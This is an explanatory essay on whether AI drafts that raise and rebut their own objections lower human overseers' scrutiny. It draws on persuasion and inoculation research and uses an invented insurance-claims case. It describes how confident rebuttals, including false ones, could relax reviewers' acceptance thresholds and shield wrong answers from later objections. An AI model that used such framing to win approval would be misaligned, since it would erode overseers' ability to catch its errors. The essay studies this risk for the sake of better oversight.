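# Do AI Systems That Raise and Rebut Their Own Objections Lower Human Scrutiny?

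## What is a self-objection, and what would lowered scrutiny look like?

Many organisations now let AI systems draft answers that a person must approve before anyone acts on them, such as a diagnosis, a change to a computer program, or a decision on a benefit claim. The system usually explains its answer, and the explanation often raises an objection and replies to it. A self-objection is an objection that an AI system raises against its own answer. It can help the reviewer by identifying a place where the answer might be wrong. But research on persuasion suggests that text that raises and answers objections can convince people more than a one-sided case does, and can leave them with a belief that is hard to change with later evidence. Reviewers might then catch fewer of the system's errors.

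An invented case makes the terms concrete. An insurance company has an AI system draft decisions on claims, and a member of staff approves or rejects each draft. A homeowner claims for damage from a burst pipe. The draft could be a one-sided message, which gives only reasons for its conclusion:

> The company should pay. The policy covers sudden escapes of water, the plumber dates the burst to 14 January, and the homeowner's premiums were up to date.

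A nonrefutational two-sided message mentions an opposing argument without refuting it. If the system adds the following lines to its draft and stops there, it has written an unrebutted self-objection:

> However, the policy excludes homes that have been empty for more than 30 days, and the homeowner went abroad on 5 December.

A refutational two-sided message states the opposing argument and refutes it. In an AI system's draft this takes the form of a rebutted self-objection, which the system answers in favour of its original conclusion:

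> One might object that the policy excludes homes that have stood empty for more than 30 days, and the homeowner went abroad on 5 December. But a neighbour moved in on 2 January, after 28 days, so the exclusion does not apply.

A general hedge, such as a closing line that the answer may contain mistakes, is not a self-objection, because it gives the reader nothing specific to check.

Suppose the reply about the neighbour is wrong. Page nine of the policy defines a home as empty unless the policyholder or a relative lives there, so by 14 January the house had been empty for 40 days and the company owes nothing. Someone who reads the version without the rebuttal still has a question to settle and may check page nine, whereas someone who reads the rebutted version has already been given an answer to the same question.

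The member of staff is an overseer, someone whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this work into monitoring (noticing that something is wrong) and intervention (stopping or changing it). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act also requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

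### The inoculation analogy

In psychology, inoculation means making a belief more resistant to later attack by first showing people weakened or refuted versions of the attack. The comparison with vaccines goes back to the psychologist William McGuire in the early 1960s. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) describes the usual form of an inoculation message. It first warns readers that somebody is going to challenge their position, which makes them feel that the position is vulnerable. It then raises a few of the likely challenges and refutes them. For example, a message meant to keep teenagers from smoking might warn them about pressure from friends, quote a friend who thinks smoking is harmless, and explain why the friend is wrong. The protection also extends to arguments that the message never mentioned, which researchers call "umbrella protection".

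In the insurance case, the protected belief is that the company should pay, and the weakened dose is the objection about the empty house together with its reply. The attack is any genuine objection that a colleague raises or the overseer thinks of afterwards, such as the definition on page nine or a doubt about whether the neighbour ever moved in. Umbrella protection would be the most troublesome part. An overseer who has watched the system deal with the empty house might become slower to ask whether anybody had left the heating on, which the draft does not mention. The designers of a health campaign want this kind of resistance because they have good reason to think that smoking is harmful. In oversight, nobody yet knows whether the answer is right, and the overseer's objections are part of finding out.

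Inoculation theory fits self-objections imperfectly in two ways. Compton and colleagues require that the audience already hold the attitude in question, but an overseer who opens a new draft has no opinion about the claim, so the same few sentences would have to create the belief and protect it. Drafts also tend to lack the opening warning, though researchers disagree about how much the sense of threat matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a different technique, which adds requests for an unwanted behaviour to a model's training prompts so that the model does not learn to produce the behaviour unasked.

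Philosophers have studied the same pattern by asking what a hearer ought to believe. In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) considers speakers who make a claim and warn that the hearer will soon meet contrary evidence, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that they have already taken it into account. Begby reasons that a hearer who is justified in taking a speaker's word is also justified in trusting the speaker's assessment of the evidence. The warning can then make it reasonable for the hearer to discount the contrary evidence when it comes. Begby calls the exploitative use of this "epistemic grooming", but also sees an honest use in guiding people with limited time and knowledge through complicated evidence.

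Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning by itself gives a listener no reason to discount people who disagree. If a passer-by tells me that others will defend a Supreme Court ruling but that it was wrong, I have no reason to discount the next person who defends it. If a professor of constitutional law tells me the same, I may have a reason, but it comes from what I already knew about the professor. Butzer's objection is stronger in oversight than in ordinary conversation, because the overseer has to judge whether the system is right about this claim and so cannot assume that it is. A good record on earlier claims is some evidence, but that record existed before the system raised any objection.

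A rebutted self-objection usually contains more than Begby's bare warning. An overseer can check the 28 days and the neighbour, and if those details are correct, the objection has lost its force. Butzer also grants that preemption can persuade people whether or not it deserves to. The danger in a claims office is that the reply persuades a reader who never checks the details.

### Five outcomes

"Lowered scrutiny" can refer to several things, and an experiment that measures one of them may be silent about the rest.

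The simplest measure is acceptance, meaning whether the overseer approves the draft or reports being convinced by it. Most persuasion research measures something close to this. Acceptance alone tells us little about oversight, because an overseer should approve a correct draft, and a message that wins more approval for correct drafts does some good.

Readers also come up with their own objections, which psychologists call counterarguing. An experimenter can measure this by asking people to list the thoughts they had while reading and counting how many oppose the answer. Checking effort is what the overseer does to test the draft, such as opening the policy, ringing the neighbour or recounting the days. Time spent and documents opened are rough measures of it. Counterarguing and checking can occur separately, since someone may wonder about the heating and never ask, or may open every document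 out of habit without doubting the answer.

The missed-error rate is the share of wrong drafts that the overseer approves. To measure it, the experimenter has to know which drafts are wrong. Later resistance is the overseer's reluctance to reopen the file when contrary evidence arrives after approval, such as an electricity bill a week later that shows no consumption in the house in January. Inoculation research is mainly about this later stage. An overseer could miss no more errors than before at first reading and still be more stubborn afterwards.

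Checking effort is the easiest of these to misread, because it can fall while accuracy rises. A self-objection might point the overseer to the clause on empty houses, so that they read one page instead of skimming twelve and catch the mistake. The effort checking takes also affects overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments in which online workers solved mazes with an AI system's help. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. A highlighted route that visibly ran into a wall did reduce it, most of all on the hardest mazes. Checking also costs money, and a company whose staff redo every draft has little use for the system. Less checking is harmful only if it lets through too many errors,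 and how many is too many depends on how much damage the errors do.

### Discernment and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, offers a way to measure lowered scrutiny. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory with tasks such as deciding whether a tone has sounded. We can apply it to oversight by assuming that each output gives the overseer some impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs make a better impression on average than wrong ones, but there is overlap, and the overseer accepts any output that makes a good enough impression. Either the overseer's threshold for accepting outputs or the difference in how correct and wrong outputs look can therefore change.

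Let H be the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, which is the missed-error rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, measures discernment, or how well the overseer can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. It is 0 for an overseer who can't tell them apart and increases as they get better at it. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold, or how much support the overseer requires before accepting an output. At 0 the overseer favors neither acceptance nor rejection, and below 0 they lean towards acceptance.

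This example uses invented figures for 100 drafts, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. In the baseline column, the system writes one-sided messages. The other two columns show two effects that self-objections could have.

| | Baseline | Threshold relaxes | Reader learns something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts accepted (of 80) | 64 | 74 | 72 |
| Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | 8 | 13 | 4 |
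| H | 0.80 | 0.925 | 0.90 |
| F (missed-error rate) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Discernment d′ | 1.09 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Threshold c | −0.29 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 76 | 81 | 88 |

When self-objections inform the reader, discernment nearly doubles, missed errors fall by half and the threshold hardly moves. If they only relax the threshold, discernment stays about the same and the overseer approves both correct and wrong drafts more often. Right decisions then rise from 76 to 81, but missed errors also rise, from 8 to 13. A company that scored its overseers on the percentage of right decisions would record an improvement, because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by four to one and approving more readily therefore adds more right decisions than missed errors. Somebody who approved all 100 drafts unread would score 80, compared with 76 for the baseline overseer.

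Whether the relaxed threshold does harm depends on the price of each kind of mistake. Compared with the baseline, the overseer wrongly rejects 10 fewer correct drafts (6 where it used to be 16) and misses 5 more errors. The company is worse off once a missed error costs it more than twice as much as a wrong rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, gives the general rule for the best threshold. In that work a hit is an error caught, so the rule has to be turned round to fit H and F. If the costs include what the company forgoes by deciding wrongly, the overseer should accept a draft when the impression it makes is at least k times as likely to come from a correct draft as from a wrong one, where

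k = (share of wrong drafts ÷ share of correct drafts) × (cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a wrong rejection)

With 20 wrong drafts and 80 correct ones, the first factor is 0.25. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct draft, k is also 0.25, and the best threshold at baseline discernment is c = −1.27. This is laxer than anything in the table, and the overseer lets through about 15 of the 20 errors. If missing an error is four times as bad, k is 1 and the best threshold is c = 0, which is stricter than the baseline. The overseer then misses about 6 errors but rejects about 23 correct drafts.

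Relaxing scrutiny is not always harmful. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The AI advice was right 77% of the time, but when correct advice contradicted a person's first judgment, the person accepted it in only 34% of cases. Many of these people would have done better to accept more advice. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so accepting its advice more often would have helped a good deal.

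AI support can shift people's decision threshold without significantly changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Compared with no help, a recommendation lowered the threshold, c, by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, and people who knew more about the task shifted as much as the others. This was the threshold for declaring a theme present, which is not quite the same as the threshold for accepting an AI system's answer.

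Claims of diligence can also make an overseer more likely to reject an answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave restaurant recommendations to five language models acting as overseers, and varied how thoroughly the recommending system claimed to have verified its choice. The overseers caught nearly every error regardless of the claim, but some rejected more correct recommendations when the claims were more elaborate. In the most susceptible model, the rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. This is weak evidence about people, because the overseers were machines and were always shown the review that exposed each error, but it is a reason not to assume that a display of diligence necessarily lowers a reader's scrutiny.

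Both measures have limits. d′ is independent of the threshold only if the impressions that correct and wrong outputs make follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no decisions alone cannot show whether they do. Small samples are a more common problem. An overseer who accepts none of the wrong drafts has an F of 0, for which z is infinite, so researchers add half a case to each count. If the table's increase from 8 to 13 missed errors came from two real batches of 20 wrong drafts, a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. An experiment that counts only how many answers people accept is much easier to run because it needs no wrong answers.

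## Do messages that answer objections persuade more than one-sided ones?

Researchers have compared one-sided and two-sided messages since the Second World War. On average, messages that raise and refute objections persuade slightly more people than one-sided messages, while messages that mention objections without refuting them persuade slightly fewer. But results vary so much between experiments that these averages are a poor guide to how readers of a particular AI system will react.

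### The wartime radio experiment

In early 1945 the US Army believed that too many soldiers expected a quick end to the war and wanted training programmes to correct them. Producers of such programmes often disagreed about whether to mention opposing arguments. Some feared that this would only raise doubts, while others thought that soldiers who disagreed would silently rehearse their own arguments and resent hearing none of them on the radio. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested the question and published the results in 1949. Schramm (1960) reprinted their account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

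In both of their radio programmes, a commentator concluded that the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version ran for 15 minutes and covered the distances involved, Japan's stockpiles, the size of its army and the determination of its people. The two-sided version added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval victories and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator raised each advantage where it was relevant without changing the conclusion, and so conceded the opposing points more than refuted them.

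The soldiers filled in a survey in the first week of April. A week later, eight platoons heard the one-sided programme, eight heard the two-sided one and eight heard neither. All the men then answered the same questions about the war again, in a questionnaire presented as a survey of their opinions of the programmes or of their training meetings. The researchers could match both questionnaires for 625 men. They took the percentage who had raised their estimate of the war's length by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage who had lowered it, and corrected for the change among men who had heard no programme.

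| Soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected less than two years of war | 36% | 48% |
| Expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |
| Expected two years or more, had not finished high school | 64% | −3% |
| Expected two years or more, had finished high school | 39% | 54% |

Over the whole group, the programmes did about equally well. The two-sided one worked better on men who disagreed with the commentator, and the one-sided one on men who already agreed. The one-sided programme's advantage looks fragile. The last two rows show that high school graduates who already agreed also responded better to the two-sided programme, so the advantage came entirely from the less educated men who agreed, probably fewer than 30 for each programme. Hovland and colleagues calculated that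 a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but they had divided the sample in several ways before finding it.

The soldiers did not find the two-sided programme more complete. Of those who heard it, 42% said that it took all the important facts into account, compared with 48% for the one-sided programme. The researchers attributed this to both programmes' failure to mention that Russia might join the war against Japan. Less than a week before the broadcasts, Moscow had announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Tokyo. When asked which important topics were missing, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided programme wrote that it had left out Russian help, compared with 13% for the one-sided programme. Among men who expected a short war, the two-sided programme's advantage was 16 percentage points for those who were not counting on much Russian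 help and 7 points for those who were.

Hovland and colleagues concluded that a message which appears to weigh both sides may "boomerang" if it leaves out an important counterargument that its audience knows. In the insurance case, an overseer who remembers how the policy defines an empty home will probably think less of a draft that discusses empty homes and overlooks the definition, but an overseer who has never read page nine has no reason to think anything is missing.

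### Refutation, topic and credibility

Later researchers separated messages that refute the opposing arguments from messages that only mention them. In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) gives the main results as correlations, where a positive number means that the two-sided message persuaded more. The average was 0.08 across 42 studies of messages that refuted the opposing arguments, and −0.05 across 65 studies of messages that only mentioned them.

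These differences are small. If equal numbers of people read each version and half of all readers end up agreeing, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54 in every 100 readers of the refutational message agree, compared with 46 in every 100 readers of the one-sided message. A correlation of −0.05 means a gap of 5 readers in every 100 in favor of the one-sided message.

Earlier work by Mike Allen, another communication researcher, produced the same ranking. Liekefett and Becker (2026), in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, cite a 1990 study by Allen and colleagues, which used 17 different messages, and Allen's 1991 meta-analysis. The number of messages matters because most persuasion experiments use a single example of each kind. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compare this to studying how men and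 women differ by measuring one man and one woman. Allen's meta-analysis also tested whether the audience's initial view determines which kind of message works better, as the wartime results suggested. The pooled studies did not fit that prediction, but the difference between refuting objections and only mentioning them did explain the results.

O'Keefe's meta-analysis also separated consumer advertising from other topics, and persuasion from credibility, which is how trustworthy and competent the audience finds the source. Compared with one-sided messages:

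| Two-sided message | Persuasion | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Nonrefutational, not advertising | Lower | No significant difference |
| Refutational, advertising (few studies) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Nonrefutational, advertising | No significant difference | Higher |

An advertiser who admits a minor drawback seems honest and loses little by it. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising was even more favourable to two-sided messages. Liekefett and Becker report that, in research of this kind, two-sided advertisements made their sources seem more credible, improved attitudes to the brand and strengthened intentions to buy. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded Eisend's data from their own review because it included several results from the same participants, which they did not want to treat as separate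 evidence.

The non-advertising rows are the better comparison for an AI system's draft. If those results also hold for AI systems, a rebutted self-objection should make overseers trust the system more and accept its answer more often. An unrebutted one should make them accept it slightly less often without reducing the system's credibility. How much the reply matters may also depend on the objection. Liekefett and Becker mention advertising research in which refutation was especially important when the drawback concerned something buyers cared about. The whole claim depends on the point about empty homes, so raising it without a reply would probably lose a draft more support than admitting to a misspelt street name.

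A credible source is also more persuasive, whatever the form of the message. Hovland and colleagues found that one Army film changed fewer opinions among soldiers who thought it was propaganda than among those who thought it was meant to inform. Hovland and Walter Weiss later pointed out that the suspicious soldiers might have distrusted anything they saw on a screen, so they gave students identical articles under the names of trusted and distrusted sources, such as a medical journal and a mass-circulation picture magazine. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the advantage had disappeared four weeks later.

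Two-sided messages may have most of their advantage with suspicious audiences. In three advertising experiments, people who were sceptical of advertising were more willing to buy after seeing two-sided advertisements than one-sided ones, because they found the two-sided ones more credible. Less sceptical people responded equally to both. If the same is true of people who oversee AI systems, an AI that raises and rebuts its own objections would have the largest effect on sceptical overseers, whose doubts their employers rely on. Willingness to buy doesn't show whether those overseers would be wrong to be persuaded, since a source that admits its weaknesses may deserve more trust.

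### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices the writer of a persuasive message might face, including O'Keefe's data on two-sided messages. The table shows their results for two-sided messages and, for comparison, two other choices. *r* is the average correlation.

| Choice | Studies | Participants | Average *r* | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
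|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided or one-sided | 107 | 20,111 | −0.002 | −0.035 to 0.030 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 1,684 | 0.190 | 0.109 to 0.268 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 4,697 | 0.225 | 0.182 to 0.268 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

The confidence interval is the plausible range for the average effect over all settings of this kind. With more than 20,000 participants, that average is known quite precisely, and it is close to zero. The prediction interval is the plausible range for the effect in the next setting, such as a new study with a different message and different readers. If *M* is the average effect, the usual formulas are approximately

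confidence interval = *M* ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = *M* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average effect. τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, which measures how much they vary between settings, and *t* is about 1.98 for 107 studies. The published intervals imply that SE is about 0.017 and τ about 0.14. More studies would bring SE closer to zero, but if settings really do differ that much, τ would stay near 0.14 and the prediction interval would remain wide even after a thousand more experiments.

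If half of all readers agree, as above, then at the upper end of the prediction interval 64 in 100 readers of the two-sided message agree, compared with 36 in 100 readers of the one-sided message. At the lower end, these figures are reversed.

The average for two-sided messages is close to zero partly because it combines two opposite effects. Refutational messages average 0.08 and nonrefutational ones −0.05, which comes to 0.001 when weighted by the number of studies. Considering only refutational messages moves the centre of the prediction interval but may not narrow it much. If refutational studies vary among themselves as much as the whole set does, their interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.36, and the refutational message would be more persuasive than the one-sided one in roughly seven new settings out of ten. This is a rough calculation, but O'Keefe and Hoeken found the same problem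 in their review. Of the 93 averages they calculated for a particular kind of message or audience, 90 had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative effects.

The insurance company needs to predict the effect in one new setting, where its own staff will read drafts written by one AI system in one style. Since the prediction interval spans zero, the company cannot tell from the literature whether rebutted self-objections will make its staff accept more drafts or fewer. The interval also applies only to settings similar to those already studied, and most of these involved an audience that somebody wanted to persuade and that had no duty to look for mistakes. The uncertainty about overseers is therefore wider than the interval.

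O'Keefe and Hoeken note that small effects can have large consequences when a message reaches many people. An AI system may draft thousands of decisions, so even a gap of 54 to 46 would change many of them. But using one system on thousands of claims does not bring its effect closer to the average in the literature. If its way of answering objections happens to be unusually persuasive to the staff who read it, it will remain so across those claims.

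The company could run its own test, but it would need about 1,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08. The median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had 161. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that the averages in their review may be too high, because studies with small effects are less likely to be published.

Such a test should also separate the effect of the objection from the effect of the facts that come with it. The rebutted draft in the insurance case mentions the neighbour and the 28 days, which the one-sided draft omits, and Hovland's two-sided programme was four minutes longer than the one-sided version. Of the 30 choices, giving more evidence was one of only two for which the prediction interval excluded zero. If overseers accepted more of the rebutted drafts, the extra facts might be the reason. An experimenter could check this with a third draft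 that gave the same facts about the neighbour as support for the claim rather than as an answer to an objection.

O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures concern differences between messages, so both kinds can persuade even when the average difference is near zero. Both wartime programmes changed many opinions, and they did so about equally across the whole sample.

### Newer tests on people with firm beliefs

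Many of the older studies used topics on which people had no strong views. In studies from 2022 and 2024, Mengran Xu and Richard Petty examined moral convictions and other strongly held attitudes. According to Liekefett and Becker's summary, two-sided messages that acknowledged the reader's own position made people say they were more open to the opposing view, especially if their attitudes were strong, but did not change the attitudes themselves. Liekefett and Becker add that some of the questions about openness may have measured little more than whether people liked the message.

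Openness could still be useful in oversight, because people in Berger and colleagues' data often rejected correct advice. An overseer who has already decided to refuse the homeowner's claim might read a correct draft more fairly if it first acknowledged the reason for refusing. But the same acknowledgment would also get a wrong draft a fairer reading, and Xu and Petty's measure cannot show whether people then tell correct drafts from wrong ones.

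Liekefett and Becker's own experiments, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in February 2026, went against the idea that two-sided messages generally work better. They recruited 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. In the main conditions, participants read one text about individual studies that had found evidence for homeopathy and another explaining that the evidence as a whole shows no benefit beyond placebo. After each text, they rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy. The first two experiments varied the order of the texts. In both, more people gave up their belief when the favourable studies came first, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second.

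The third experiment, with 516 people, added a one-sided message that described only the scientific consensus. This message changed the most minds, and three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The fourth presented the favourable studies first and asked participants to rate the research before describing the consensus. It did not differ significantly from the one-sided message, but this does not prove that the two were equally effective. When the researchers left out the rating question, the order of the texts made no significant difference. They had preregistered their prediction about order, but the comparison with the one-sided message was exploratory.

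All of these participants initially disagreed with the message, and Hovland's two-sided programme worked better than the one-sided version among such people. The result may have differed here partly because the homeopathy messages countered the favourable studies only with the wider consensus, without explaining what was wrong with them. Liekefett and Becker call this an indirect refutation. They also cite earlier research in which reports of even slight disagreement among scientists made people less sure of a claim. Some believers may have learned from the two-sided message that scientific studies supported their view.

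Refutation is therefore a matter of degree, and the two labels in the meta-analyses don't capture all of the variation. An AI system might answer the objection about the empty house by saying that, on balance, the evidence still favours payment. That looks like a rebuttal but gives the overseer no reason to think the exclusion doesn't apply. Judging by the homeopathy results, such a reply could make the draft less persuasive than leaving the objection out. A reply that gives a specific fact, such as the date the neighbour moved in, is closer to what O'Keefe counted as refutation, but it can be just as specific when the fact is wrong.

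### Agreement and error

The studies in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and O'Keefe's earlier work on two-sided messages also covered credibility. None of these measures can separate a lower acceptance threshold from better discernment. The correlation of 0.08 between refutation and persuasion could arise either because refutational messages give readers good reasons or because readers take the presence of a reply as a sign that somebody has dealt with the problem.

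O'Keefe finds it encouraging that people who refute objections to their view tend to persuade more, because people who argue responsibly should answer objections. This is reassuring if the answers are sound. For oversight, researchers would also have to test whether readers notice a false statement in a reply that looks sound.

The wartime experiment comes closer to such a test than its designers could have known. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, just over three months after victory in Europe, so the forecast that the war would last at least two more years was badly wrong. Most military experts had believed the forecast, and the soldiers had reasonable grounds to believe it too. But every man the researchers counted as persuaded had moved further from the truth, and among those who had expected a short war, the two-sided programme moved more men than the one-sided one did.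 No programme gave a correct forecast, so we cannot tell whether the men would have responded differently to one.

The soldiers who wrote that the programmes should have mentioned Russia had found a real gap in the argument, since Russia did enter the war against Japan a week before the surrender. The two-sided programme led more soldiers to notice this gap than the one-sided one did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if self-objections always made people less critical. But these men already knew the missing fact from that week's news, whereas an overseer in the claims office would have to open the policy to find what was missing.

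## Do answered objections make a belief harder to change later?

Answering an objection usually makes a belief harder to change later. The average effect is moderate, but it can be large even when one-sided and two-sided messages persuade equally well at first, so a test that measures only initial acceptance can miss it. Most of the experiments, though, tested whether answering objections protects beliefs that people already held.

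### The atomic bomb broadcasts

In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine, who had worked on the Army radio experiment, and the psychologist Irving Janis published a similar experiment with an extra step. Severin and Tankard describe it in *Communications Theories* (1979). Two recorded radio programmes claimed that Russia was at least five years away from making atomic bombs in quantity. The one-sided programme argued that the Russians lacked some crucial secrets, effective spies and enough industry. The two-sided programme also briefly mentioned Russia's uranium mines in Siberia, its many top scientists and its industrial growth since the war.

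Participants completed an opinion questionnaire and, several weeks later, heard one of the programmes. A week after that, half of each group heard a different speaker argue that Russia had probably already developed the bomb. This counterpropaganda included arguments that the two-sided programme had not mentioned. Everyone then estimated again how long Russia would take to start producing bombs in large numbers. The table shows the percentage who had moved towards the first programme's conclusion, minus the percentage who had moved away from it.

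| First programme | No counterpropaganda | Counterpropaganda a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% |

Among people who heard no counterpropaganda, the two programmes were about equally effective, as in the wartime experiment. The counterpropaganda removed almost all of the one-sided programme's effect, but only 8 of the 69 points the two-sided programme had gained.

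If the insurance company's staff responded in the same way, they would approve one-sided drafts and drafts that rebut objections at the same rate, but the type of draft would affect how readily they reopen a file. A trial that counted only approvals would not detect this effect.

The experiment used one topic and one pair of programmes, so O'Keefe and Hoeken's warning about single messages applies to it. The two-sided programme also protected a doubtful belief. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so the speaker the audience resisted was closer to the truth than the programme they had believed.

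### McGuire's truisms

Lumsdaine and Janis described the audience of the two-sided programme as "inoculated", and William McGuire developed the comparison into a theory. He assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. An unchallenged belief would then be like a body raised in a germ-free environment. People who hold it feel confident but have had no practice in defending it, so a strong attack does a lot of damage. More arguments for the belief would help little, because people who already think it obvious have no reason to study them. A weakened attack would show them that the belief needs defending.

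To test this, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis looked for beliefs that hardly anyone in their culture questioned, which they called cultural truisms. Two examples were that people should brush their teeth after every meal if possible and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis. People who had read nothing about the truisms rated them 13.26 on average, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true).

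The experiment, published in 1961, had two one-hour sessions two days apart. In the first session, participants worked with either supportive material, which gave arguments for a truism, or refutational material, which gave arguments against it and refuted them. In the second, they read a strong attack on the truism. Each person also read an attack on one truism they had received no defence for. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages that Severin and Tankard report.

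| Defence before the attack | Average belief after the attack | Share of the damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 0% |
| Supportive | 7.39 | 11% |
| Refutational | 10.33 | 56% |

Without a defence, the attack moved people from near-certainty to the doubtful half of the scale. Supportive arguments did little to reduce this loss of belief, while refuted objections prevented more than half of it.

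Some participants wrote their own defences and others read prepared ones. According to Severin and Tankard, reading protected beliefs better than writing. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) judged from the published averages that the two worked equally well. On either account, reading someone else's rebuttal is enough to protect a belief, and an overseer given a finished draft is also reading someone else's rebuttals.

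*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) also found that supportive arguments strengthened beliefs more than any other treatment before an attack, but protected them least once the attack came. Judging a message by how convincing people find it can therefore be misleading, because a message that makes readers more confident may also leave them easier to sway later.

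### Objections that the message never mentioned

The attacks in the first truism experiment used the same objections that people had already seen refuted, and it is unsurprising that people discount an objection after reading a reply to it. In another 1961 study, Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refuting some objections would also protect a belief against different ones. The protection was almost as strong, and final beliefs did not differ significantly between people who met new objections and people who met the ones they had seen refuted.

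Papageorgis and McGuire had expected this for two reasons. Seeing some objections fail might make later objections less credible, and discovering that a belief can be attacked might prompt people to think of further arguments for it. Either effect would be a problem in an overseer. If a colleague asked whether anybody had left the heating on, the overseer might already take objections to the claim less seriously, or might have spent the time since approving it thinking of reasons to pay.

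McGuire gave 168 students at the University of Illinois health messages to read under the pretence of testing their analytical ability. One refutational message, for example, defended the truism that everyone should see a doctor once a year by answering the objections that annual visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. Students then read an attack containing either stronger versions of those objections or new ones, such as the claim that check-ups would turn people into hypochondriacs. They read everything in one sitting. The table shows average belief on the 15-point scale.

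| Defence before the attack | No attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive arguments only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutations alone gave almost complete protection against the objections they addressed, but none against new ones. When students also read supportive arguments, the protection extended to new objections. McGuire proposed that refutations make people want support for their belief, but that people then need either time to think of some or a message that supplies it. The earlier studies had allowed that time by leaving days between the defence and the attack.

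An AI system's draft normally says why the company should pay and then answers an objection. Because it contains both kinds of material, the bottom row is the closest match. If McGuire was right, the overseer could be more resistant to new objections to the draft's conclusion as soon as they finish reading it.

In half of the conditions that combined a defence with an attack, McGuire had students read the attack first. Defences read after the attack restored beliefs about as well as defences read before it protected them. An overseer who takes a colleague's doubt back to the AI system and asks for a reply is in the same position as the students who read the attack first, and a persuasive answer could remove the doubt.

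Protection against unmentioned objections matters more for oversight than protection against the ones in the draft. If the system's reply about the neighbour is wrong, the overseer can find the error in the draft, and the company can check a sample of replies for accuracy. Neither check covers the heating, because the draft doesn't mention it. If the neighbour really had lived in the house and the policy counted this as occupation, the rebuttal would be entirely correct, but it could still make the overseer less receptive to a separate, valid reason to refuse the claim.

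This would also weaken review where the company needs it most, because the company relies on people to raise the objections that the system misses. If people discount those objections because the system has answered others, even accurate self-objections do harm that checking the replies won't prevent.

### Threat, refutation and the average effect

An inoculation message combines threat, the sense that a belief is vulnerable, with refutational preemption, the raising and refuting of likely challenges. In a 1964 synthesis, McGuire argued that people respond to such a challenge by thinking of arguments for their own position, which then help them resist stronger attacks.

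AI drafts usually lack an explicit warning, but Fransen and colleagues note that an unexpected counterargument can be threatening by itself. An objection introduced with "One might object" may therefore be enough to create that threat.

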